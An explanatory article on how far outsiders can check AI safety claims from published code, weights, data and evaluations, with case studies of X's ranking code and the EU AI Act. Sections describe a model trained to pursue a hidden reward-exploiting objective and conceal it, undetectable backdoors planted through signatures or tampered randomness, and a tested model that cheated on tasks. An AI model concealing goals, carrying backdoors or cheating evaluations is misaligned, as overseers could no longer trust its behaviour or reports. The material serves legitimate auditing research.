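# Community review of AI safety claims through open-source governance, and its limits for proprietary and air-gapped systems

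## What does it mean to say that the community can review an AI system's safety?

In community review of AI safety, people whom the developer has neither hired nor selected examine its safety claims and are free to publish what they find. The practice comes from open-source software, where programmers publish their source code online and strangers read it, report faults and propose fixes. AI developers, and public bodies that use AI, now also publish material such as program code, the instructions that steer a model, trained models, test sets and policies. They often say that anyone can therefore check whether the system is safe, but whether that is true depends on what they published, who examines it, and how much of the running system it covers.

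Here, a safety claim is a statement that an AI system will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it only rarely, and it must be specific enough to be shown false. "Our assistant refuses 99% of requests for help with forging identity documents" qualifies because somebody could count the refusals, while "Our assistant is safe" is too vague to check. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, add that nobody can assure an AI system's safety without knowing its intended use, since the harms people accept in a school differ drastically from those they accept in a hospital.

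An open-source system is one that anyone may use, study, modify and share. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition for software since 1998, issued one for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the trained parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition on existing models passed Pythia, OLMo and T5, among others, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. The Initiative says its definition does not guide or enforce responsible development, so a dangerous model can still qualify as open source.

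Most of what people loosely call open-source AI is open-weight AI, which means outsiders can download the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers announce an "open" release while holding back the training data or part of the code. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that source code once meant the complete blueprint, whereas open weights are only the finished artifact.

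Open-source governance means running a project in public, with an open repository, a visible change history, public reports of problems and stated rules for who decides. A company can release a model's weights without this kind of governance, for example by uploading them once and never answering questions about them. A vendor can also keep its model secret while running the code of a safety filter as a well-run open-source project.

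### What a deployed system consists of

People who use an AI product never meet the bare model. They use a deployed system, meaning everything that produces the answers they receive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws the same line: models are the engine, and an AI system combines one or more of them with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. One official description that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces treats ChatGPT this way, as the GPT-4o model plus a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The layers that can change an answer are these:

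- the weights of the model, or of each model if there are several;
- the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions and reaches the model before the user's message does;
- the filters, also called guardrails: separate programs, often small models themselves, that check what goes into the main model or what comes out of it;
- the routing, which decides which model handles a given request (a cheap one for easy questions, say);
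- the tools that the model can operate, such as web search, email or a payment service;
- the data sources it draws on while answering, such as an organisation's internal documents;
- the settings, from the degree of randomness in the model's wording to the score at which a filter blocks a message.

An operator can change any one of these layers without changing the others. If the operator raises the score at which the filter blocks text, more harmful text gets through even though the model's weights are unchanged. The layers also interact. François and colleagues imagine a banking assistant that can read balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payment rules. A reviewer who inspected each tool separately would find nothing wrong, but together the tools would let the assistant move money out in three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning, avoiding the alarm that a single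 transfer of $30,000 would have set off.

That is why François and colleagues treat safety as at least as much a property of the system as of the model. For the same reason, reviewers who are told that the code is public still need to know which layer it belongs to.

### Openness as a property, an action or an effect

Part of the confusion about public review comes from people using "open" to mean three different things, which *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) separates. Openness can mean properties of a release, such as its licence terms and which components are available. It can mean people's ability to use, study, modify and share what is released. Or it can mean the effects people want from it, such as transparency or autonomy. The distinction comes from a taxonomy in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025), which distilled 98 concepts of openness,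 including open surgery and trade openness, from across academic fields.

Developers control the properties of a release but have much less control over the actions and effects. A release can have every property of openness and still fail to achieve its purpose, which Paris and Rismani call a failure of openness. Their example is computing power. A licence may allow anyone to modify a model, but most people cannot do so if retraining takes more hardware than they can afford, and developers cannot change chip prices or export controls.

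Their longer example is a fictional organisation that releases a language model for a minority community's dialect. It publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under terms that let anyone do anything with them. It hopes that local developers and schools will adapt the model and so gain some autonomy over the technology they use. The release has every open-source property, but the community may still not gain that autonomy. Speakers may not know what "open source" means, and so may never learn that they can download the parameters and change them. They may lack money or training, or face legal restrictions on their digital infrastructure. Institutions that do adapt the model may find after a year that they cannot maintain it without the organisation's help.

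The scenario carries over to safety with one substitution. Suppose the organisation also claims that the model almost never produces incitement against a neighbouring group. Checking that takes people who speak the dialect well enough to recognise a veiled threat and who also know how to test a language model. The licence permits them to do the work. It does not bring them into existence. (An invented case shows that such failures are possible, of course, and gives no idea how common they are. Paris and Rismani offer no count.)

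Existing standards for openness mostly cover only one meaning of "open". The Open Source Initiative defines it by actions, the four freedoms. Other frameworks check for properties, such as whether documentation exists. "The community can review it" is a statement about actions, but readers tend to take it as a statement about effects, that somebody has reviewed the system and that it is safer as a result.

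### The case for public review

In October 2023 Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated an open letter, with more than 1,800 signatories, which declared that on AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". In November 2024 the two institutions brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy people to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. In their June 2025 write-up of the results, François and colleagues conclude that openness, which for them covers transparent weights, interoperable tools and public governance, can improve safety in three ways: outsiders can scrutinise systems independently, many parties can build protections instead of one, and people from different cultures can have a say in what counts as harm.

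Some of their reasons are concrete. Testers need a model's probability scores to calculate standard measures of how well it separates harmful from harmless text, and they can't get those scores from a company interface that returns only finished answers. Developers who hold the whole stack themselves run less risk from a supplier's unexpected model update. There is also a precedent in computer security. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the field broadly agrees that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

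The proceedings contain the considered judgement of working groups, but no measurements comparing open systems with closed ones. Several contributors work for organisations that release open models or tools, such as Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral. The groups nonetheless acknowledged that there are few safety benchmarks in languages other than English, few tools for monitoring a model in use, and weak defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

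An economic version of the argument comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Their starting point is that machines can do more and more work cheaply while people's capacity to check the work stays scarce. They write the total stock of oversight as

S(total) = S(firm) + Ω × S(public),

where S(firm) is the expertise inside the developer, S(public) is the expertise outside it, and Ω, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree of openness. Raising Ω works through two channels. With open weights, researchers anywhere can attack the model, study its internals and rerun safety benchmarks, so that anyone can confirm or falsify a safety claim without taking the developer's word for it. That lowers the cost of checking, and more claims become worth checking. The other channel is variety of use: thousands of organisations run the model in different languages, industries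 and legal systems, and each deployment can bring to light a failure that the developer's own products would never have shown.

Catalini and colleagues concede that openness may also produce more extreme cases of misuse, but they expect the average harm to fall. They call the net effect an empirical question, though they think defenders will probably prevail because most people who deploy models act in good faith.

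Because the formula multiplies Ω by S(public), full openness adds nothing if no outsider has the relevant skill or spends time on the system. That is a worry because, in the same paper's model, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so checking costs more in the frontier fields where mistakes take years to show. Catalini and colleagues predict that scarce experts will go where budgets and legal liability are high, and volunteer review of a public repository has neither.

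Some researchers want to go further than releasing models. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for researchers to register their test plans in advance and to publish datasets, intermediate versions of the model and evaluation pipelines from the outset, so that peers can audit continuously. It cites engineering standards that already require fully reviewable evidence. The main objection is that the analogy with software does not hold, because nobody wrote a language model's behaviour line by line, as people wrote the Linux kernel, and its weights cannot be read the way code can. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that transparency for language models does not bring the benefits that open-sourcing brings for software, and that knowledge of the weights, data and training pipeline makes attacks more likely to succeed. It accepts that an open-weight release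 is sometimes the best choice.

Secrecy also has a drawback that the objection does not resolve. Özcan and colleagues observe that when developers do have safety frameworks, outsiders cannot verify that the developers follow them or that the frameworks work.

### Four conditions

Both sides can be right, because "publication" can mean many things. A public file supports a safety claim about a deployed system when the file bears on the claim, competent people examine it, someone acts on what they find, and the file is what the system actually runs.

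Whether published material is relevant to a safety claim depends on which part of the system the claim concerns. A claim about what an assistant refuses to do concerns its weights, system prompt and filters, so the chat window's source code is irrelevant, however clean it is. Reviewers can easily miss this because a large repository looks like a lot of disclosure.

A system has been examined only if people with the right skills have actually checked it. The open-source argument that many eyes find the faults assumes that people are looking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, similarly finds that releases of code and data are increasingly common in its field, but the independent checks that would establish safety remain partial, easy to evade or dependent on the developer's permission.

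Someone who controls the system then has to respond, because reporting a fault doesn't make any user safer until the operator has fixed it and installed the fix. Paris and Rismani take this point from safety engineering, which treats working feedback, such as a channel for reporting errors, as part of what keeps a system safe.

People used to working with software tend to forget the last condition, that the published item is what runs. Someone who downloads an open program and builds it can know what is on their own machine, but someone who uses an AI service gets answers from someone else's computer. Tan and colleagues report that even researchers with official access often cannot tell which version of a model they are testing or whether it matches the one the public uses.

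Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. Even if a hundred experts review a filter's code and the developer fixes every fault they report within a day, their work does not affect the system's answers when the operator has switched the filter off.

### An agency publishes its filter

A hypothetical government agency gives its staff an AI assistant built on a company's closed model. The assistant runs on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. The agency publishes three things in an open repository: the code of the filter that screens requests, the policy on what staff may use the assistant for, and a suite of 2,000 test requests for help with forging identity documents. It announces that the assistant refuses 99% of such requests and that the public can check its work.

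The agency deserves credit for making a claim specific enough to be wrong. The published items help outsiders assess it only in part. The policy defines what the agency counts as a forbidden request. This helps with what the Singapore Consensus calls validation (whether this is the right system to build), but hardly at all with verification (whether the agency built it right). With the test suite, readers can interpret the 99% figure as 20 failures in 2,000 tests, if that is how the agency counted. They can also see what the tests leave out, perhaps requests in other languages or requests split into innocent-looking pieces. But they cannot run the tests on the assistant itself, so the suite falls short of an open evaluation, which outsiders can repeat.

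The filter code looks like the strongest item, and a little arithmetic shows how far it goes. Let f be the share of forbidden requests that the filter blocks, and m the share that the model refuses among those the filter lets through. The system as a whole refuses

f + (1 − f) × m.

Suppose outside researchers run the published filter on the published tests and find that it blocks 60% of them. For the agency's figure to be right, the model has to refuse 97.5% of the remainder. If it refuses only half of them, the system's rate is 80%. Nobody outside can measure the model's refusal rate, m, because the model is closed and the network is isolated, so the researchers have shown only that the system stops at least 60% of those tests. Even that minimum assumes that the repository contains the complete filter. Many filters are themselves trained models, and if the agency published the program around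 such a model without its weights, outsiders cannot measure f either.

A public repository proves that competent people could have examined the material, but it is not known whether any did. Reports from named reviewers describing what they tried would show whether the material had been examined, but the agency has pointed to none.

Outsiders can see, at best, only part of how the agency responds to findings. The change history can show that the agency accepted a correction to the public code. But someone must then carry the corrected filter to the isolated network and install it, and no outsider can observe that step.

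Reviewers also don't know whether the agency runs the published filter, and they can't find out from the repository. The agency may use an older version, set a higher blocking score, or exempt some staff from the filter. The system prompt, routing and settings are not public either.

The 99% figure may still be true, and the agency may have tested the whole system carefully in private. If a reviewer discovers that the filter misses every request written in Portuguese, the agency should fix the filter, but the discovery does not refute the 99% figure, because the model may refuse the requests that the filter misses. Finding no faults would not confirm the figure either.

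## What can outsiders verify from public code, weights, data and documentation?

Besides filters and policies, some developers publish the code around the model, some publish the model's weights, a few publish the training data, and most publish some documentation. Even if the operator runs exactly what it published, each kind of material supports only some safety claims.

### Why code settles less in AI than in ordinary software

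A payroll program follows its source code, so a programmer can check whether it could pay someone twice by finding the lines that issue payments and reading the conditions around them. The source code contains this information even if it is long and badly written.

The code of a language model mostly specifies arithmetic. It turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and passes the result to the next layer. The same code will run a model that refuses to help forge a passport and a copy retrained to help. The two differ only in their weights, and no single weight is an instruction about passports. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) surveys several tools for examining a model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, which identify patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. But it also reports that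 even developers have limited insight into how their own models work.

Public code is good evidence for claims that hold regardless of what the model outputs. For example, if the code makes a payment only after the user presses a button, the model can't pay anyone on its own. But most AI safety claims are about the outputs themselves, and code is poor evidence for those.

### Seven kinds of published item

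The claims in this table are ones that the developer of an invented assistant might make.

| Published item | A claim it can confirm | A claim it can refute | A claim it cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | "The assistant cannot make a payment until the user presses Confirm." | "Conversations never leave our servers." | "The assistant rarely gives dangerous medical advice." |
| Guardrail code (without the filter's weights) | "Every message passes through the filter before it reaches the model." | "The filter screens every language." | "The filter catches 95% of requests for forged documents." |
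| System prompt | "We instruct the assistant to give a crisis line's number to anyone who mentions suicide." | "We never instruct the assistant to keep users talking." | "The assistant always gives the number." |
| Weights | "The bare model refuses 99% of our 2,000 test requests." | "Nobody can retrain the model to drop its refusals for under $1,000." | "Our product, with its filters and tools, leaks no customer data." |
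| Training data | "The data contain none of the weapons manuals on this list." | "We removed all patient records." | "The model cannot work out how to build a weapon." |
| Training code and checkpoints | "Safety training raised the refusal rate from 70% to 99%." | "We never rewarded the model for pleasing users." | "Nobody planted a backdoor during training." |
| Model card | "We warned users not to rely on the model for medical advice." | "We safety-tested the model in every language we sell it in." | "The model fails only 2% of our safety tests." |

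Application code is the closest of the seven to ordinary software, and reviewers can check it the same way. A single line that sends each conversation to an outside analytics company would disprove the claim that conversations never leave the developer's servers.

Guardrail code usually has a mechanical part and a filter that judges messages. The mechanical part decides which messages go to the filter and what happens to those the filter flags. Anyone who reads code can check this part, and they might find that it skips messages in languages the filter doesn't support. If the filter is a trained model, reviewers can learn no more from its code than from any other model's. If it is only a list of forbidden words, they can work out exactly what it blocks.

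A published system prompt, such as those xAI publishes for its Grok assistant, is good evidence of what the operator wanted. But a model doesn't follow instructions as reliably as a computer runs code. It may follow an instruction nine times in ten and drop it in a long conversation, and reviewers can't tell from the wording how often that happens.

Outsiders can check much more when they have the weights. Tlaie and Farrell sort outside access into levels, from black-box (the tester sends inputs and reads outputs) through grey-box (the tester also sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word) to white-box (the tester sees everything). People who download the weights have white-box access to the model. They can rerun the developer's tests, retrain the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, and trace which parts of an input led to an answer. Tlaie and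 Farrell compare purely black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. White-box access is still better for refuting safety claims than for confirming them, because one successful attack disproves the claim that no attack works, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove it. Outsiders also can't use the weights to check the other layers of the product.

Reviewers with access to the training data can search it for material that should not be there. Finding one patient record disproves the claim that the developer removed them all. Confirming that none remain takes the complete data, because a sample can miss rare records. If a reviewer draws 10,000 documents at random and finds no patient records, they can say with 95% confidence only that such records make up less than about 0.03% of the data (three divided by the sample size). In a collection of a billion documents, that could still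 mean 300,000 records. Even with the complete data, reviewers can't determine what the model learned from it, because a model may piece together a dangerous procedure from harmless chemistry textbooks.

Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves at intervals during training. Outsiders can measure what safety training changed by running the same tests on checkpoints from before and after it. The training code shows what the developer rewarded. For example, a scoring rule that adds points for users' approval would refute a developer's claim that it never rewarded the model for pleasing users. Outsiders would have to repeat the training to establish that the code and data produced the final weights, and few can afford to do that for a large model.

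A model card is a document in which the developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. By itself, the card lets outsiders confirm only that the developer said something, such as a warning, and its figures are as reliable as the developer. Outsiders can also check the card against the developer's other claims for contradictions, for instance if the sales page mentions tests in every language and the card lists tests in English only.

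### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an experiment, called an "auditing game", that bears directly on the value of different kinds of access (summarised in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). One group of researchers, the red team, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Reward models have biases towards certain features that don't make an answer any better. The red team trained its model to exploit known biases of this kind and not to reveal that it was doing so.

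The red team then gave the model to several blue teams, who did not know its objective. One team had only black-box access, meaning it could send the model inputs and read the outputs but had neither the weights nor the training data. The others could also examine the model's internals with interpretability tools and analyse samples of the training data. The black-box team failed, while several of the others identified both the hidden objective and the biases the model was exploiting. Their success relied heavily on the data samples.

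That team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure can't show which of the two it needed more. No team had the weights without the data, which is the usual position of people who review open-weight models. The successful teams relied on data samples, which suggests that such reviewers would find the search harder, but the experiment did not test whether they would fail.

### Backdoors that even full access does not reveal

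Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, a reviewer cannot detect a planted backdoor even with the weights, the training data and the training code.

The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, a model that sorts applications into "approve" and "reject". The bank checks the model's accuracy on past applications and is satisfied. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision. The company can now sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that alters the last few digits of the loan amount so that the bank approves the loan. The bank's accuracy tests will not find the backdoor, because such altered applications almost never turn up by chance.

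The formal definition follows the same story. Honest training produces a classifier h that labels every input x as either +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces another classifier, h̃, together with the secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a nearly identical input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient, roughly, if its running time stays manageable as the model grows.

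Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to build a hidden backdoor into a model. One works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. In outline, the altered classifier checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest, and flips its answer if they do. People who can only send inputs and read outputs have no practical way to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even seeing examples of doctored inputs would not help them make a new one. These guarantees hold as long as nobody can forge the signatures, and much of everyday internet security relies on the same assumption. They don't extend to reviewers who have the weights, because those reviewers might spot the signature check.

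The other kind survives full inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple types of model that use randomly chosen features: random Fourier features and a neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer runs the correct training program on the correct data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. Reviewers who see the weights, the data and even those random numbers still cannot distinguish the tampered model from a clean one. The proof for the Fourier model assumes that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, and the proof for the network assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, though cryptographers routinely make such assumptions.

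The result rules out a general guarantee that full access is enough to find a backdoor. It does not cover large language models, and it is not evidence that any particular public model contains a backdoor. Tlaie and Farrell list methods that look for backdoors in a model's gradients, meaning how its output shifts when its inputs or weights change slightly. Those methods may well catch clumsy tampering, but a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor. This matters for community review because many guardrails are themselves classifiers, often trained by another company.

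Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The user could retrain the model a little, but the signature backdoors can survive that. Adding random noise to each input can help if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it. More promisingly, somebody other than the trainer could supply the random numbers and then verify the whole computation, though this requires much more work than ordinary training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them.

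### X's "For You" code

The social network X has repeatedly published parts of its recommendation system since 2023, presenting each release as proof of transparency. The releases make a good test case, even though the system isn't a chatbot, because they differ in what X included and researchers have said fairly precisely what they could do with each.

Twitter (now X) first released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed it for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The code showed the system's overall structure, but trained models did the ranking, and Twitter withheld both the models and the user data behind them for privacy reasons. Outsiders could not run the system to see why it had recommended a given post. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that an algorithm without its data was mostly "smoke and mirrors".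 Twitter also withheld the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared that people would use the code to game the system.

Narayanan thought the most useful disclosure was the engagement formula, which Twitter had to publish separately because it was not in the code. For each user and post, models predict the probability p of every possible reaction, and the system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

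score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author responded to counted as much as 75. Narayanan could conclude from the formula and the code that Twitter heavily weighted signs that a user disliked a post, and that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. He could not say how many more people saw those posts as a result, because that depends on how users respond over time, and only Twitter had the data.

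In January 2026 X published a new version, whose ranking model is derived from xAI's Grok. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, examined the repository and found a single upload with no history, no trained model, no training data and no values for the weights in the formula. The code for advertising was missing too, although X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised it ten days earlier. The documentation described the code as "representative" of the system X uses internally, apart from some optimisations for scale. X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons".

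So the release contained less than the 2023 one on the point that had been most useful. Readers could see that a predicted block lowers a post's score and a predicted reply raises it, as heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains, but not by how much. They also could not check whether the feed favours any political side. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun of Cornell University, who called the code "redacted" and said that auditing the system with it was "not really possible at all". It also quotes Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks for his research and had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argued that any political preferences had moved out of the readable code and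 into the trained model. For example, a model that has learned that anger holds people's attention could favour angry posts without a programmer writing a rule to do so.

PPC Land concluded that X was quietly suppressing posts with external links because the January code did not predict clicks on those links. But the settings that X published in August include a positive weight for those clicks. Outsiders could not tell whether X had changed the system in between or the January code had been a poor guide to it.

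In *xAI*, Bessi (2026) describes the January code as readable but not runnable, and counts 187 changed files and more than 18,000 added lines in an update of 15 May. In July Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and to let outside reviewers confirm that X was running that code. In *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, Hutchinson (2026) was sceptical because Musk had also promised regular updates to the 2023 code, which Hutchinson says X never made.

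The release of 13 August was the most substantial so far. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the published codebase grew to between 10 and 15 times its previous size. It also restored the weights, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report, lists many of them:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
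|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Sharing a copied link | 20 |
| Clicking an external link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply now has five times the weight of a repost, down from 27 times, though the models behind the two formulas are different. The published weights are easy to misread because they multiply predicted probabilities. People soon claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, dividing a report's penalty of 234 by a like's weight of 0.5, and within a day X added a note to the code to correct them. The average probability that a viewer will report a post is more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like, so on average the predicted report takes away less than half of what the predicted like adds.

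Social Media Today quotes X as saying it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether the system is fair. The release made this partly possible. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's claim that outside researchers with early access trained and ran Phoenix, the part of the system that scores posts, which was impossible in January. But Antipov's inventory of the release lists training code, artificial data and scaled-down configurations, and no trained production model. A copy that outsiders train on artificial data has the same design as X's model but has learned nothing from X's users, so its rankings can't show whether the real feed is fair. Anyone worried about unfair suppression would first want to see the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules, but X withheld them,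 saying that spammers would exploit them.

By measuring the feed, researchers found a pattern that nobody could have found from the code alone. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* describes a study by Ziv Epstein of MIT, Michael Bernstein of Stanford and colleagues, in which 715 American adults installed a browser extension that recorded the posts X showed them. Posts from accounts they followed generally matched their stated values, while posts the algorithm recommended tended to conflict with them, more so for Democrats. The researchers suggest that people often reply to posts to argue, and that the system treats those replies as interest. The published weights fit that explanation, since a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like.

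### What the EU AI Act requires of open-source models

X chose what to publish and when. The European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists four documents that developers must produce. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from two of them. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm.

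| Document | Who gets to see it | Do exempt open-source models owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information on capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into their own systems | No |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | The Act requires the policy but not its publication | Yes |
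| A summary of the content used for training | The public | Yes |

The two remaining duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *EU AI Act* (2025). An explanatory notice from the European Commission confirms that developers of open-source models must provide the training summary too. It is the only one of the four documents that the Act makes public, and it is mainly meant to make training data more transparent and protect copyright holders. A safety reviewer might learn from a summary that the developer used medical forums, for example, but couldn't use it to search for patient records. Nor would it provide the kind of data samples that the successful teams in the auditing game relied on. According to the consultancy inno3, the Act's idea of open source doesn't guarantee access to the training data or a practical chance of reproducing the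 model.

The technical documentation bears most directly on safety claims because it contains the evaluation results. The Act keeps this documentation confidential, and exempt developers don't have to write it at all. The reasoning may be that outsiders can test an open model themselves, and they often can when testing the model on its own. But to learn what the developer tested and found, they depend on what it chooses to disclose in the model card.

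## How does open code differ from open evaluation?

An evaluation is open when outsiders can inspect it, rerun it on the system in question and report freely on what they find. Publishing a model's code and weights doesn't guarantee this, because the developer may not release the safety tests. If a model card reports that the model fails only 2% of those tests, outsiders need both the model and the tests to check the figure. An evaluation can sometimes be open even when the system's code is closed.

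### What it takes to repeat a safety test

Someone who wants to repeat a safety test needs seven things:

- the test items, meaning the requests or tasks that the testers gave the model;
- the test software, which sends the items to the model and collects its answers;
- a fixed version of the model, so that the second test examines the same thing as the first;
- the settings, including the system prompt and the temperature (how much chance goes into the choice of each word);
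- the grader, a person or program that decides which answers count as violations, along with its instructions;
- the transcripts, which are the full records of the original run;
- permission to run the test and publish the result.

*EvalCards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting evaluations, asks developers for several of these, such as the prompts and links to the evaluation code. But an outsider who has six of the seven can still be held up by the missing one. The test software, for example, limits the length of answers, and if it cuts them short, a dangerous passage near the end never reaches the grader.

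The model version used in an evaluation can easily become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether eight open models on a commercial hosting service would analyse the structure of a prompt the same way twice. Within ten weeks the service had withdrawn four of the eight, so nobody can rerun the study as designed. People may still be able to download those models, though a copy on another host can behave differently. When a company retires a closed model, outsiders have no copy to run.

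However, Sarkar had kept the raw outputs and could audit the study's conclusions without rerunning any models. Some conclusions failed the audit. For instance, switching between two equally defensible ways of combining repeated measurements changed the results for four of the eight models. An outsider who had the published ranking but not the transcripts could not have found this.

Transcripts also let readers check how much a result depends on the scoring rule. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.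 METR reported both estimates, but if it had reported only one, readers would have needed the transcripts to work out the other.

Researchers can have everything they need for an evaluation except permission. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) is a set of safety-test prompts in Kazakh, available only through a request form because it covers child exploitation and self-harm. Its terms forbid running the prompts on production systems without authorisation. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that a researcher who has the prompts and an account with a commercial chatbot still needs authorisation to test it.

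Published replications seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, none of which cited a replication, outside audit or external attack study of its central claim. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

### Four combinations

A system's code and weights can be open or closed, and so can its evaluation, which gives four combinations.

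*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) comes close to having both open. The study tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, so outsiders can get the models and the requests. The main grader was a closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and once Anthropic withdraws it, nobody will be able to repeat the grading exactly. For a closer look at one of the tested models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen used an open-weight grader instead. That model's behaviour varied between runs on 27% of requests with the closed grader and 32% with the open one.

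Outsiders can also run public tests on closed models. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four commercial models from 2024 a public set of chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of the rewritten requests, and the other three models with fewer than 15%. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used scores on the harmless-looking original questions to estimate what those versions could do.

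Much of the software for such tests is public. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect as open source in 2024. Testers supply the items, a grading rule and the name of a model, and get back scores and a log of every exchange. Inspect works with closed models through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, automates more of the work. One model plays the user and sets up situations that might lead the tested model to misbehave, and another model grades the transcripts. Because the first model writes new messages each time, no two runs contain quite the same conversations. If an outsider's result differs from Anthropic's, reviewers can tell only from the transcripts whether the tested model behaved differently or just faced different situations.

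Public test software doesn't make an evaluation open by itself. A company can run Inspect in-house on secret test items and publish only the score.

When both the model and the evaluation are closed, outsiders can judge the model only from a report. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and judged it a low-risk improvement on earlier models. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Invited evaluators often get deeper access than the public, so their findings may well be better informed. But readers can't rerun the evaluation, and they don't know what METR would have written if it hadn't needed approval.

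The remaining combination is an open model with a closed evaluation. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an example, even though anyone can download and test them.

### The review of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that attackers could retrain the models to be harmful and that OpenAI could not take them back. So before the release, the company altered copies of the larger model to make them as dangerous as possible, then tested them. It concluded that even these copies did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI uses that label for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

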